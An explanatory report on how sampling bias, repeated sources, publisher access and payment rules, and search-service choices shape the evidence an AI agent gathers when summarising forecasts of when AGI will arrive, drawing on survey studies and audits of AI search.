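Researchers can measure a sample's bias only when they know the true answer. Covid vaccination in the US was an unusually good test case because the government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

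| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 percentage points |

In April 2021 the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. The Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider margins of error, which contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official count may have been wrong, but a 5% error would have changed each overestimate by only about three percentage points.

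The surveys recruited people differently. Delphi–Facebook recruited active Facebook users. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

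*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the Bradley study, objected that Meng's framework does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias. It also argued that no single number can measure a survey's quality for every purpose, and that the data defect correlation does not help to assess how well a survey tracks trends. In response to the first point, the published study calculates the correlation from the total error, which includes any effect of question wording. This makes the result a general index of data quality, no longer strictly a correlation between people's answers and their presence in the sample. On trends, the study found that both large surveys overestimated how quickly vaccination was rising. Similarly, an agent that uses a standing feed to report each month how far AGI forecasts have moved can't assume that the feed's bias will cancel out,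 because the bias may be changing too.

These studies cover surveys, and nobody has calculated an effective size for an agent's feed on AI timelines. Meng's formula would apply to such a feed unchanged, but the feed's ρ is unknown.

### Weighting the sources

If the inclusion probabilities are known, the bias is easy to remove with inverse-probability weighting, which gives each person a weight of 1 divided by their chance of inclusion. In the invented example, a person with a 0.5 chance gets a weight of 2, and people in the other two groups get weights of 5 and 10. The 10, 10 and 3 people in the feed then count as 20, 50 and 30, and the weighted average is 2043.8, the true mean.

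*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, a review by Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), explains that the two standard versions divide the weighted total by different numbers. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by the population size, and the Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights. In the example, both are 100. But suppose that by chance only one late forecaster reached the feed instead of three. The weights would add up to 80, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the arrival of AGI would be the year 1632. The Hájek estimate would be 2039.8, which is more sensible but still four years early.

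Weighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few people, since each late forecaster represents ten. By a standard formula, the uneven weights reduce the 23 sources to the equivalent of about 17. Weighting is still better than leaving the feed unweighted, which makes it equivalent to only 3.6 sources.

For this to work in general, someone has to know the inclusion probabilities, or at least their ratios for the Hájek version. If an editor guessed 0.05 for the late group instead of 0.1, the weighted average would be 2047.5, nearly four years too late. Nobody knows these probabilities for AI forecasters, and an agent can't work them out from its feed alone. Meng points out that everyone in a sample has the same inclusion indicator, 1, so the sample contains no direct information about how inclusion relates to people's views.

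Survey researchers usually estimate each person's chance of taking part from traits such as age and education, then weight the responses accordingly. This removes the bias only if those traits account for the link between people's answers and their chance of taking part. Bradley and colleagues found that Household Pulse overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points, even though its responses were weighted by education and race.

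Kawano and colleagues simulated the problem using census records of about 1.5 million Californians. They drew skewed samples of about 74,000 people, with biases like those of good, typical and very poor online panels. These samples were equivalent to about 255, 64 and 7 random respondents, respectively. The researchers combined each one with a random sample of about 7,300 people and weighted the skewed sample by age, race and sex, although income had largely determined who was in it. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true local figures 85%, 61% and 3% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

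An auditor of an AI feed could make the same mistake by weighting forecasters by profession. If people publish because they expect AGI soon, the published forecasts within each profession will still lean early. Including the answer itself when estimating the probabilities worked much better in the simulation, keeping the intervals' success rate at 79% or more. But that requires a random sample in which people give their answers. For AI timelines, this would mean surveying forecasters at random, including those who never publish a date.

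Another option is to use a correction estimated from past data. Chooi adjusted the 2024 survey using the average correlation from 2016 and reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both elections, but bias can change. In Germany, seven of the eight earliest vaccination surveys underestimated the rate, while most of the later ones overestimated it, so a correction based on the early surveys would have made many later ones worse. For AGI forecasts, there is no past result from which to estimate a correction.

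Weighting also requires that everyone in the population has a nonzero chance of appearing in the feed. Suppose the 30 people who expect AGI in 2060 never publish. The feed then contains 10 people who say 2029 and 10 who say 2040, and correct weights make them count as 20 and 50 people. The weighted average is 2036.9, which is the true mean for the 70 people who can reach the feed but almost seven years too early for the full 100. Weighting cannot correct this error because the feed contains no late forecasters to weight. Bethlehem's general rule is that the remaining bias equals the missing group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between the two groups' means, which here is 0.3 × (2036.9 − 2060). This error is larger than that of the unweighted feed that included a few late forecasters.

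### Copies and false agreement

A feed can also grow without adding any new forecasters. Suppose one of the ten forecasters who said 2029 is well known, and twelve more articles repeat that person's forecast. The feed now has 35 documents but only 23 forecasters. If the agent treats each document as a separate forecast, the share for 2029 rises to 63%, the average falls to 2034.8, and even the median drops from 2040 to 2029.

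Thirteen documents that agree on a date would be fairly strong evidence if their writers had reached it independently. If they all repeat one person, they also repeat any mistake in that person's reasoning. In general, n documents whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For exact copies r is 1, so any number of them counts as one document. Forecasters who read the same essays and watch the same benchmarks are likely to have partly correlated errors. If r is 0.3, twenty documents are worth about three independent ones.

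Repetition seems to sway language models, even when it adds no new source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 openly available models on conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and organisations. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, most models favoured the agency. When the social media table appeared twice under the same username, every model favoured the repeated version. The average shift was 30 percentage points, compared with 34 when the second copy had a different username. Putting both usernames above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points, which suggests that the models responded mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of people behind it.

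Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and the facts were fictional, so they had no other knowledge to draw on. A current agent with time to reason may do better, especially when the copies are identical. It would struggle more with twelve articles that each reword the same forecast without naming its source.

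## What payment and access rules put within an agent's reach

How likely an agent is to include a forecast depends partly on whether the publisher lets software read the page and how much it charges. An agent will miss a relevant forecast if the site blocks the agent or charges more than the agent is allowed to spend.

### How an agent gains access

Many web pages are open to anyone, including software. A site owner can publish a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which parts of the site they may visit. Crawlers are programs that collect pages in bulk, usually to build a search index or train a model. The file is only a request (Brinsa, 2026, *Journalism Is Being Rebuilt for Buyers Without Browsers*), so a crawler's operator can ignore it. *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the two companies said in October 2026 they would honour a shared robots.txt signal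 against AI training. Because the signal is about training, a page that carries it may still turn up in an agent's search results.

Some site owners block AI crawlers through Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. A forecaster who starts a blog behind Cloudflare may therefore be blocking those crawlers without thinking about it. An agent could still find the blog through search, but a model answering from training alone would be less likely to draw on the blog's content.

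Owners can't always allow one use of their content and refuse another. More than 36% of the crawler activity that Cloudflare sees comes from crawlers that combine purposes such as search and training. Google's crawler is one of them, and a publisher that blocks it risks losing its place in Google's search results. Cloudflare estimates that Google can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies can. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way.

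Blocking also depends on recognising the bot. USA Today Co. admits the bots of approved partners and says it blocks about 99% of AI bots that identify themselves, but that figure excludes bots that hide what they are.

People with a subscription can read articles behind a paywall, but their agents may not be able to. This is one reason publishers have begun to sell separate feeds such as Axios Direct. An AI company can also buy a licence that covers everyone who uses its products. Two people who ask the same question may then get answers based on different articles, because only one of them uses a product from a company with a licence.

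Agents can also get a page's text from an intermediary that already holds a copy. Exa, Parallel and Tavily supply web content to AI systems, and Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, describes them as businesses that scrape the internet and resell what they find. This market is worth about $1 billion by one estimate, and Pachal writes that very little of the money reaches newsrooms. An agent's owner may therefore pay for every search without paying any of the publishers whose work the agent reads.

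### Feeds built for agents

Publishers are also changing the form agents receive their work in. According to *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the magazine publisher People Inc. is developing custom interfaces that supply an article's text with its author and publication date. Jon Roberts, the company's chief innovation officer, said that 90% of an ordinary web page is "junk" to an agent, because it only helps a browser display the page.

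People Inc. first let partners crawl its site, then moved to shared online storage, which made it easier to send updates and withdraw material. Withdrawal would help with errors like the one in LEAP's first report, which described a predicted share of panelists as a probability. If a publisher repeated that error and later corrected it, a managed feed could replace the old article in every partner's collection, but copies made by other sites would not change.

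Other publishers' experiments have less to do with contested questions. *The Economist* is testing machine-readable versions of some marketing and business material, and *Forbes* is doing the same with some product reviews. *Time* has converted pages to a simpler text format and has started showing advertisements to visiting agents.

### One paid request

Suppose an AI company's crawler requests an essay on AGI timelines from a site that uses Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), the site's owner can let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. In this example, the owner charges one cent a page.

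The crawler's operator has already registered with Cloudflare and set up a way to pay. The crawler signs each request cryptographically so that no other program can pose as it and run up charges in its name. According to Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, the server answers the first request for the essay with the code 402 ("Payment Required") and the price, USD 0.01. The crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to pay exactly that amount, and the server delivers the essay with a line confirming the charge. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the AI company and pays the publisher.

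A crawler can avoid an initial 402 "Payment Required" response by stating the most it will pay in its first request. If its limit is two cents and an essay costs one, it gets the essay and pays one cent. If the essay costs three cents, it gets a 402. Registered crawlers can also download a list of the sites that charge, which Cloudflare (2025) added so that crawlers wouldn't have to find those sites by trial and error. A crawler with no billing arrangement can't pay, so a price blocks its access.

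That makes Pay Per Crawl a poor fit for one person's agent, which may visit a site once and never return. The x402 payment standard suits it better, because the buyer needs only a cryptocurrency wallet. Cloudflare's *x402* describes the exchange. The server refuses the first request and lists the price, the currency, the payment network and the seller's address. The agent signs a payment for that amount and sends it with a second request. The server checks the payment, usually through an outside service called a facilitator, and records the transfer on a blockchain. It then returns the page with a confirmation. The currency is typically a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar.

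With older payment systems, collecting a payment below a certain price cost more than the payment was worth, according to Lohe's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (2026). Few sellers use the new system so far. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists the company's own AI Gateway, Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits among the first. They charge for computing services, data connections and tools, so an agent researching AGI timelines would find little to buy there.

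Neither scheme's standard refusal describes what is on the page, so the agent has to decide whether to pay based on the title, the address and perhaps a snippet. It may pay for an essay that repeats a forecast it has already read, or turn down an essay with an original argument.

Wagman (2026), in *AI is consuming human knowledge*, expects people to give agents spending rules, such as buying an article only if it costs less than 10 cents. An agent with that rule would skip a 12-cent essay however useful it was. DeepSeek charges $0.75 for 1,000 agent searches, according to *DeepSeek sets a $0.75 web search price as Cloudflare grades bots* (Rijo, 2026). At that price, even a one-cent page costs about as much as 13 searches, so an agent trying to save money would do better to search again for a free page on the same subject.

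### Four ways to pay publishers

Prebid, an organisation best known for open-source advertising software, published a guide in November 2026 that divides AI companies' payments to publishers into four models. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the guide. The models give AI companies different reasons to prefer some sources over others. The effects described below follow from those incentives, and nobody appears to have measured them.

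**Pay per access** charges for each page a crawler fetches. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, still in a closed trial, has a minimum price of $0.001 per fetch, or $1,000 per million fetches before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. A crawler that keeps a copy pays only once, however many answers use it. A one-cent page therefore costs a ten-thousandth of a cent per answer if it contributes to 10,000 answers, but the full cent if it contributes to one. This favours sources relevant to many people's questions, such as a famous forecaster's latest essay, over a little-known essay relevant to only a few. AdExchanger reports research by the IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, which found that crawlers return to pages they have already fetched, so the saving is smaller in practice.

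**Pay per use** charges each time an AI product uses a page in a permitted way, such as summarising it. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a trial in which AI companies report their uses and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts. The thousandth use can cost as much as the first, so popular pages lose the advantage they get from stored copies. Free pages still have an advantage, since an AI company can avoid the charge by using a free article with the same facts. Publishers must also rely on the AI company's count, whereas under pay per access they can check each charge against their own records.

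**Revenue share** divides part of an AI product's revenue among publishers according to the product's own measure of what each contributed. If the total is a fixed share of revenue, using one more source costs the AI company nothing extra, so it has no reason to avoid a source because of its price. This makes the model the least likely of the four to distort the choice of sources directly. But a rarely used publisher earns very little and may decide it isn't worth taking part. Payment can also be slow. In September 2026, Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of AI licensing deals, said that as far as he knew, publishers working with the AI search company ProRata had not yet been paid (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026).

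**Direct deals** are contracts between an AI company and a publisher. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, for example, is worth more than $250 million over five years. Most deals go to the largest publishers because a contract takes about as much work to negotiate for a small site as for a large one. If an AI company fetched a forecaster's pages 20,000 times a year at $0.001 each, the forecaster would earn $20, less than a lawyer would charge to read the contract. A large news group can supply thousands of articles under one contract. If the fee is fixed, the AI company pays nothing extra for each additional article, so it has a reason to use its licensed articles before paying for others.

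These deals increasingly affect what agents fetch. In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals covered training. By Kelly's count, training is now the emphasis in about 40–50% of deals, and deals to supply material when a user asks a question are catching up. Kelly also says mid-sized publishers are squeezed because they lack the big groups' lawyers but, unlike small sites, want more than exposure.

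A collective licence could reduce the cost of dealing with many small publishers, because an AI company signs once for the whole group. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which covers content used in AI search. A forecaster with a small blog could more realistically join a collective than get a contract with OpenAI.

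Google is testing a scheme that falls between pay per use and revenue share. It pays sites whose content contributes "significantly" to answers in Gemini and its AI search features. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that participants see a monthly sum with no explanation of how Google calculated it. A page earns money if it shapes the answer as the model writes it, but not if it only confirms a fact or appears as a link added afterwards.

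About 100 publishers take part in Google's payment scheme for AI answers, according to *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026). One earns more than $1 million a year, while several smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. Some large publishers have declined, hoping for a better offer. With so few sites paid, most of the pages behind Google's answers must come from publishers outside the scheme. For now, the scheme probably has more effect on who earns money than on what Google's models can access.

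### Where AI forecasts are published

Much of the published record on AI timelines is free to read. The Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts and 80,000 Hours all publish forecasts on open web pages, and discussion forums are usually free too. Many newsletter writers keep some posts for paying subscribers. An agent that works with text needs a transcript to use a podcast, either from the show's own site or from a vendor that sells transcripts that programs can retrieve. If it relies on a vendor, it can read only the shows the vendor covers.

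A page that people can read for free may still be closed to an agent. Anyone can read a site's robots.txt file, but a block by a company such as Cloudflare shows up only when a crawler tries to fetch a page. The site may also treat one AI company's crawler differently from another's. It is unclear how many of the podcasts, newsletters, forums and research groups that discuss AI timelines refuse agents this way.

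The largest licensing deals are with news companies, and news articles about AI timelines often report other people's forecasts. If OpenAI licenses ten newspapers that all cover the same LEAP report, its agents gain ten articles but perhaps no new forecasts. A licence adds more when the newspaper has interviewed people who don't publish forecasts themselves. Those people may be the most likely to be missing from a feed of blogs and podcasts.

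### Two audits of news sources

The best evidence that access rules change what AI systems cite comes from news. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 randomly generated news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT and Gemini never used the BBC as a source, although it is the UK's most popular and most trusted news outlet. ChatGPT used *The Guardian* in 58% of its answers, *The Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none.

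IPPR attributes part of this pattern to access. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, while *The Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. ChatGPT didn't use the BBC in any of 100 queries, which is hard to explain except by access, because a tool that chose sources by popularity or reputation would surely have used it at least once. But Perplexity used the BBC in 36% of its answers, even though the BBC had threatened it with legal action the year before.

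The effect of the licence is harder to isolate. *The Guardian* was also Gemini's most common source, appearing in 53% of answers, which a deal with OpenAI can't explain. The newspaper is free to read and covers a wide range of subjects, so it might have done well without a licence. A publisher's relationship with a company also doesn't determine what each of the company's products will show. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, used the BBC in 52.5% of cases, while Gemini never did. The AI Overviews figure is based on only 61 queries, because Google produced no overview for the other 39.

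Paywalls appear to keep much less from agents than the BBC's refusal did. For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four models with web search about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026. The questions named the topic but not the outlet, as an ordinary user's might. They then checked whether each answer included reporting specific to the original article, such as its main findings or the people it named. The answers did for 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of articles from free outlets.

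In most cases the models had found the story elsewhere, through a wire service, a rival newspaper or a site that reposts articles. Some of their records showed citations of paywalled pages, with long passages reproduced word for word, so their search tools may sometimes get past barriers that stop human readers. Most of the coverage was partial, and 51% of the answers that covered an article's distinctive reporting also diverged from it somewhere. A divergence wasn't necessarily an error, because an answer that combined several accounts of the same event would also differ from the original.

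This result probably doesn't fully apply to AI forecasts. Several newspapers will report a cabinet reshuffle, but usually only one person makes a particular argument about when AGI will arrive. Other sites might repeat the date from a paywalled essay without the reasoning, so the agent would learn that someone expects AGI in 2045 but not why. Bridgman and Owen found that paywalls are effective only when an outlet's work is distinctive enough to have no free substitute.

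Closing a page also doesn't remove what a model has already learned. In 74% of answers in a separate test without web search, the models showed at least partial knowledge of Canadian news events from before their training ended. Of those answers, 92% named no source. So a publisher that blocks agents today may still influence their answers through older articles or other accounts of the same events, without readers being able to tell.

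### Whether price changes the answer

The two audits show that access rules can remove a major outlet from an agent's sources and that agents often get paywalled facts by other routes. Neither tested whether payment changes an agent's conclusion on a contested question. IPPR warns that relying on a few outlets risks narrowing the range of perspectives users see, but it counted sources and did not compare the views in the answers. An agent that lost the BBC and gained another outlet with similar reporting might still give the same answer.

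Charging for access would shift the average AI timeline forecast in a feed only if paid and free sources tended to give different dates. Suppose there are 40 forecasts, 20 early and 20 late, and half are free. If the free half contains 10 early and 10 late, an agent that never pays sees an even split. If it contains 14 early and 6 late, the agent sees 70% early forecasts. Nobody has checked which case is closer to the truth. Not all free sources lean early, since anyone can read the LEAP experts' forecasts at no cost.

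Supporters of paid access argue that it can make a feed broader. In the lopsided version of the example, an agent that bought a random half of the 20 paid forecasts would add 3 early and 7 late ones, and the early share would fall from 70% to 57%. IPPR's results may include a real case. The *Financial Times*, which charges most of its readers and has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, was ChatGPT's fourth most common source. Wagman also argues that, in the longer term, people will have less reason to produce expensive original work if AI systems replace visits to original sources and return little to those who produce them.

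Whether charging widens or narrows agents' access depends on what the publisher would do if it couldn't charge. Cloudflare says publishers asked for a way to charge because their only choices were to give their work away or lock it up. A one-cent price opens a newsletter to paying agents if it would otherwise have blocked every crawler, but closes it to agents that won't pay if it would otherwise have stayed free. The Internet Governance Project (2025) sees Cloudflare's default blocking and paid crawling as a step towards "data enclosure", in which material that used to be open comes under private control. Large news archives can open to companies that can afford them at the same time as small free sites close to everyone else.

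## What search services return to an agent

Even if an agent can open every public page about AI timelines, it reads only the few it finds through search. Which pages it reads depends on whether it searches at all, its search terms, the search service it uses, the order of the results and which results it opens.

The fullest record of this process comes from Amani and colleagues, who collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, with logs of the searches behind the answers. Because people ask different things on different platforms, the researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. The prompts came from the ChatGPT conversations, and half had originally led to a search.

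### Whether the agent searches

GPT-5.3-chat chose to search on 140 of the 1,000 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Searching more often didn't reliably improve the answers. The researchers reran the prompts on which each model had searched, this time with search turned off, and had another language model score the answers' factual accuracy from 1 to 5. Without search, GPT-5.3-chat's average fell from 3.50 to 2.81, but Claude's rose from 3.29 to 3.41. The scores came within one point of human raters' only 67% of the time, so they are weak evidence that search made Claude's answers worse, but they do suggest that many of its searches added little.

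The same product may search the web on one occasion and not on another. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* reports that after the US attack on Caracas in January 2026, a chatbot told Wired that the US had not captured Nicolás Maduro. Wired attributed the answer to the model's training cutoff. Two days after the attack, researchers at the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched and answered correctly.

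An error like that is easy to spot because the news contradicts it. If an agent answers a question about AGI from training alone, it gives opinion as it stood when its training data ended, but nothing in the answer looks wrong. Training data from before mid-2026 would not include the mathematics results that led Patel to expect superintelligence much sooner.

### How the agent words its query

Agents rarely search for the user's exact words. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in agents' first queries to the conversation's history and about 30% to the latest prompt, with some terms appearing in both. Later queries became more specific, adding dates, places and names. An agent that starts with "AGI timeline forecast" and reads a snippet about Metaculus might next search for "Metaculus AGI forecast". It would then find many results about Metaculus but probably none about LEAP.

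In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time. The results of one query can't influence others sent with it, so sending several together may partly protect against an unlucky first result.

The model's own knowledge supplied only a small share of the terms in these everyday conversations, though the share grew in later searches. That knowledge seems to matter more on harder research tasks. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports an experiment in which the share of queries that came from the model's own ideas rose to 70–80% as the search went on. The researchers also removed from the search index every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5, which had answered 44.5% of the questions correctly without tools, then got only 8.0% right. Finding no confirmation seems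 to have led it to abandon correct answers. An agent like this might also drop a forecast that few people have written about, because its searches find little support for it.

A user's guess can also influence the agent's search query. For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points for two GPT-5.6 models, while three Claude models showed no detectable loss.

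For GPT-5.6 Luna, the suggestion cut the chance of any opposing document appearing in the search results by 55.5 percentage points. Part of the drop occurred because the search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name brought up documents containing that name. A commercial service that also matches meaning might show a smaller effect. But a user who asks "Is AGI really coming in 2027?" could easily lead an agent to search for "AGI 2027", which favours pages that mention that year. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) makes the general point that people can expose themselves to one side of an issue by how they word a prompt, possibly without noticing.

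Trivial changes to a query's wording can alter the sources a search service returns. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark. They scored the similarity of the source lists before and after from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), giving more weight to the top results. Google's ordinary search scored 0.86 when they repeated a query unchanged and 0.74 after an edit. Google's AI Overviews fell from 0.69 to 0.49. Gemini scored about 0.5 either way, so its sources changed almost as much when the query stayed the same. When the sources changed more, the text of the answer tended to change more too (r = 0.62 for AI Overviews).

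Reasonable rewordings of a question about AI timelines differ by much more than a question mark. This table uses invented queries and real forecasts.

| Query an agent might write | Forecast it could well find | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027 author latest AGI forecast" | Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50% before 2029 |
| "AI safety leaders AGI survey" | 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | 50% by 2033 |
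| "AI researchers survey AI better than humans at every task" | Survey of 2,778 researchers, October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| "AI researchers survey all occupations automated" | The same survey | 50% by 2116 |

Each query is a reasonable way to ask "When will AI match people at most work?" An agent that searched only once could give an answer anywhere in a range of nearly 90 years. No published experiment appears to have varied the wording of a query about AI timelines and recorded which forecasts the search returned.

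### The wrong year in the query

Agents sometimes add an outdated year to their search queries. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Methodology*, which documents tests of OpenAI's search tool, notes that GPT-4o added "2023" to queries it wrote in March 2026. In October 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor complained in the forum thread *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* that the editor's agent searched for 2024 unless told otherwise. The person who replied blamed the underlying models, whose training data stops at some date.

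*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) fits that explanation. It found that, after training on example conversations, models behaved as if the current year were within a year of the end of their training data. In one task, the researchers used verb tense to infer which year a model treated as current. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the result only 1.7% of the time. But choosing a verb tense is very different from writing a search query, so an agent given the date may still write sensible queries.

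An outdated year does more damage in a date filter than in the search terms. As a search term, "2023" moves older pages up the ranking, but newer ones can still appear. A filter that ends in 2023 removes every later page. The developers of chat-ui, an open-source chat program from Hugging Face, fixed such a fault in 2026. According to chat-ui's *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters*, the program's instructions included the words "use actual year for past events, not today's year". This led models to avoid the current year and fill the date filters of search services such as Exa with old dates from their training. The developers replaced the wording and added today's date in a format that a model could copy into the filter.

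A timelines search limited to 2023 would miss the LEAP and summit forecasts from 2026. It would even miss the survey AI researchers answered in October 2023, because the results came out later. It might still find a relatively early forecast, such as Samotsvety's from 2023, which gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. But the agent would present an opinion from before the recent results in mathematics as if it were current.

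### Which service answers

The company that makes an agent usually chooses its search service, and different services favour different sites. In the donated conversations, ten domains supplied 21.3% of the results ChatGPT received and 32.3% of Grok's. When Amani and colleagues sent the 1,000 shared prompts, the ten most common domains supplied 47.8% of results for OpenAI's model and 29% for Grok's.

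Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok and ranked highly for DeepSeek, but were absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the others'. Some of these gaps may come from publishers' blocks and licences rather than from ranking. They matter for questions about AI timelines because much of that debate happens on podcasts and forums. An agent that never receives YouTube results can still find an interview if the show posts a transcript on its own site, but it will probably miss one that exists only as a video.

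Some agents can choose between several services that do the same job. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models make such choices. The researchers assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, for jobs such as forecasting weather and identifying languages, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each model handled every request five times, with the tools reordered so that each came first once.

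The researchers measured bias by adding up the gaps between each tool's share of the choices and an equal share, then halving the total. With five tools, an equal share is 20%. If one tool got 60% and the other four got 10% each, the score would be ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. The models' average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for favouring particular tools and from 0.17 to 0.50 for favouring particular positions in the list.

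Models tended to pick tools whose descriptions resembled the request, and scrambling the descriptions shifted their choices more than scrambling the names did. Familiarity also had an effect. After a small model received extra training on text about one tool, that tool's share of its choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. All these models are now old, and newer ones may choose more evenly. If they don't, a search service could get an agent to choose it by wording its description well, and the service's preferred sites would then fill the agent's feed.

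To correct this, the researchers had a small model list the tools that could do the job and then pick one at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice would spread an agent's searches across services over many questions about AI timelines, but any single answer would still depend on the service picked.

### Equal accuracy from different evidence

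Developers often treat search services as interchangeable if an agent gets the same score with each. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested that assumption by giving one GPT-5.4 agent the same 100 factual questions with the Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl search APIs. They kept the instructions, step limit and page-opening tool the same. The questions came from a benchmark designed to be hard for search, where results tend to conflict or be unhelpful.

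| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions where the search results supported the right answer before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Further questions where only an opened page supported it | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Share of supporting results that ranked first | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| Questions where at least one snippet contradicted the right answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |
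| Questions where the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The scores are almost the same, but the agent reached them from different evidence. Brave returned useful text most often, partly because its results contained about three times as much text as Firecrawl's. Tavily returned fewer supporting results, but half of them were the top result.

The agent also got different questions right with different services. Of the 100 questions, it answered only 10 correctly with all three services, 12 with exactly two and 22 with exactly one. At least one service led to the right answer on 44 questions, compared with 26 for the best single service. Selvam and Ghosh ran each service only once, so some of that gap may be variation between runs. With only 100 questions, the data would also fit a real difference in accuracy between services of up to about nine or ten questions.

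Equal scores on factual questions are even weaker evidence that search services are equally good on contested ones. One good page can answer a factual question. Suppose three services each return ten pages about the year a company was founded, and one page in each set gives the year. The agent can answer correctly with any of the three, whatever the other 27 pages contain. No single page settles when AGI will arrive, so the whole mix of pages affects the agent's answer. If two services have equal factual scores, but one returns eight early forecasts and two late ones while the other returns five of each, an agent would probably describe the state of opinion differently depending on which service it used.

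Combining services also helps less on a contested question. A developer can check which service led to the right answer on factual questions and learn when to use it. Combining services may widen the range of timeline forecasts, but nobody can yet check which forecast is right. If every service favours the same well-known pages, the combined results will favour them too.

The answer to one question about national borders depended on the word "continuous". The top result favoured the border between Canada and the United States, while lower snippets included the word and gave the border between Kazakhstan and Russia. The agent wrongly gave the top result's answer. It could easily make a similar mistake with forecasts. LEAP's median of 2050 applies only "if AGI arrives before 2100", and a short snippet could omit that condition.

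### More sites overall, but few in each answer

Several large studies compare AI search with ordinary search, and their results seem at first to conflict with the concentration that Amani and colleagues found. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing. Of the domains that appeared, 37% came up only in AI search and 38% in both AI and ordinary search. AI search also spread its citations more evenly, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 if every site is cited equally often and close to 1 if a few sites receive nearly all the citations. All six AI products scored lower than Google and Bing, though only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both.

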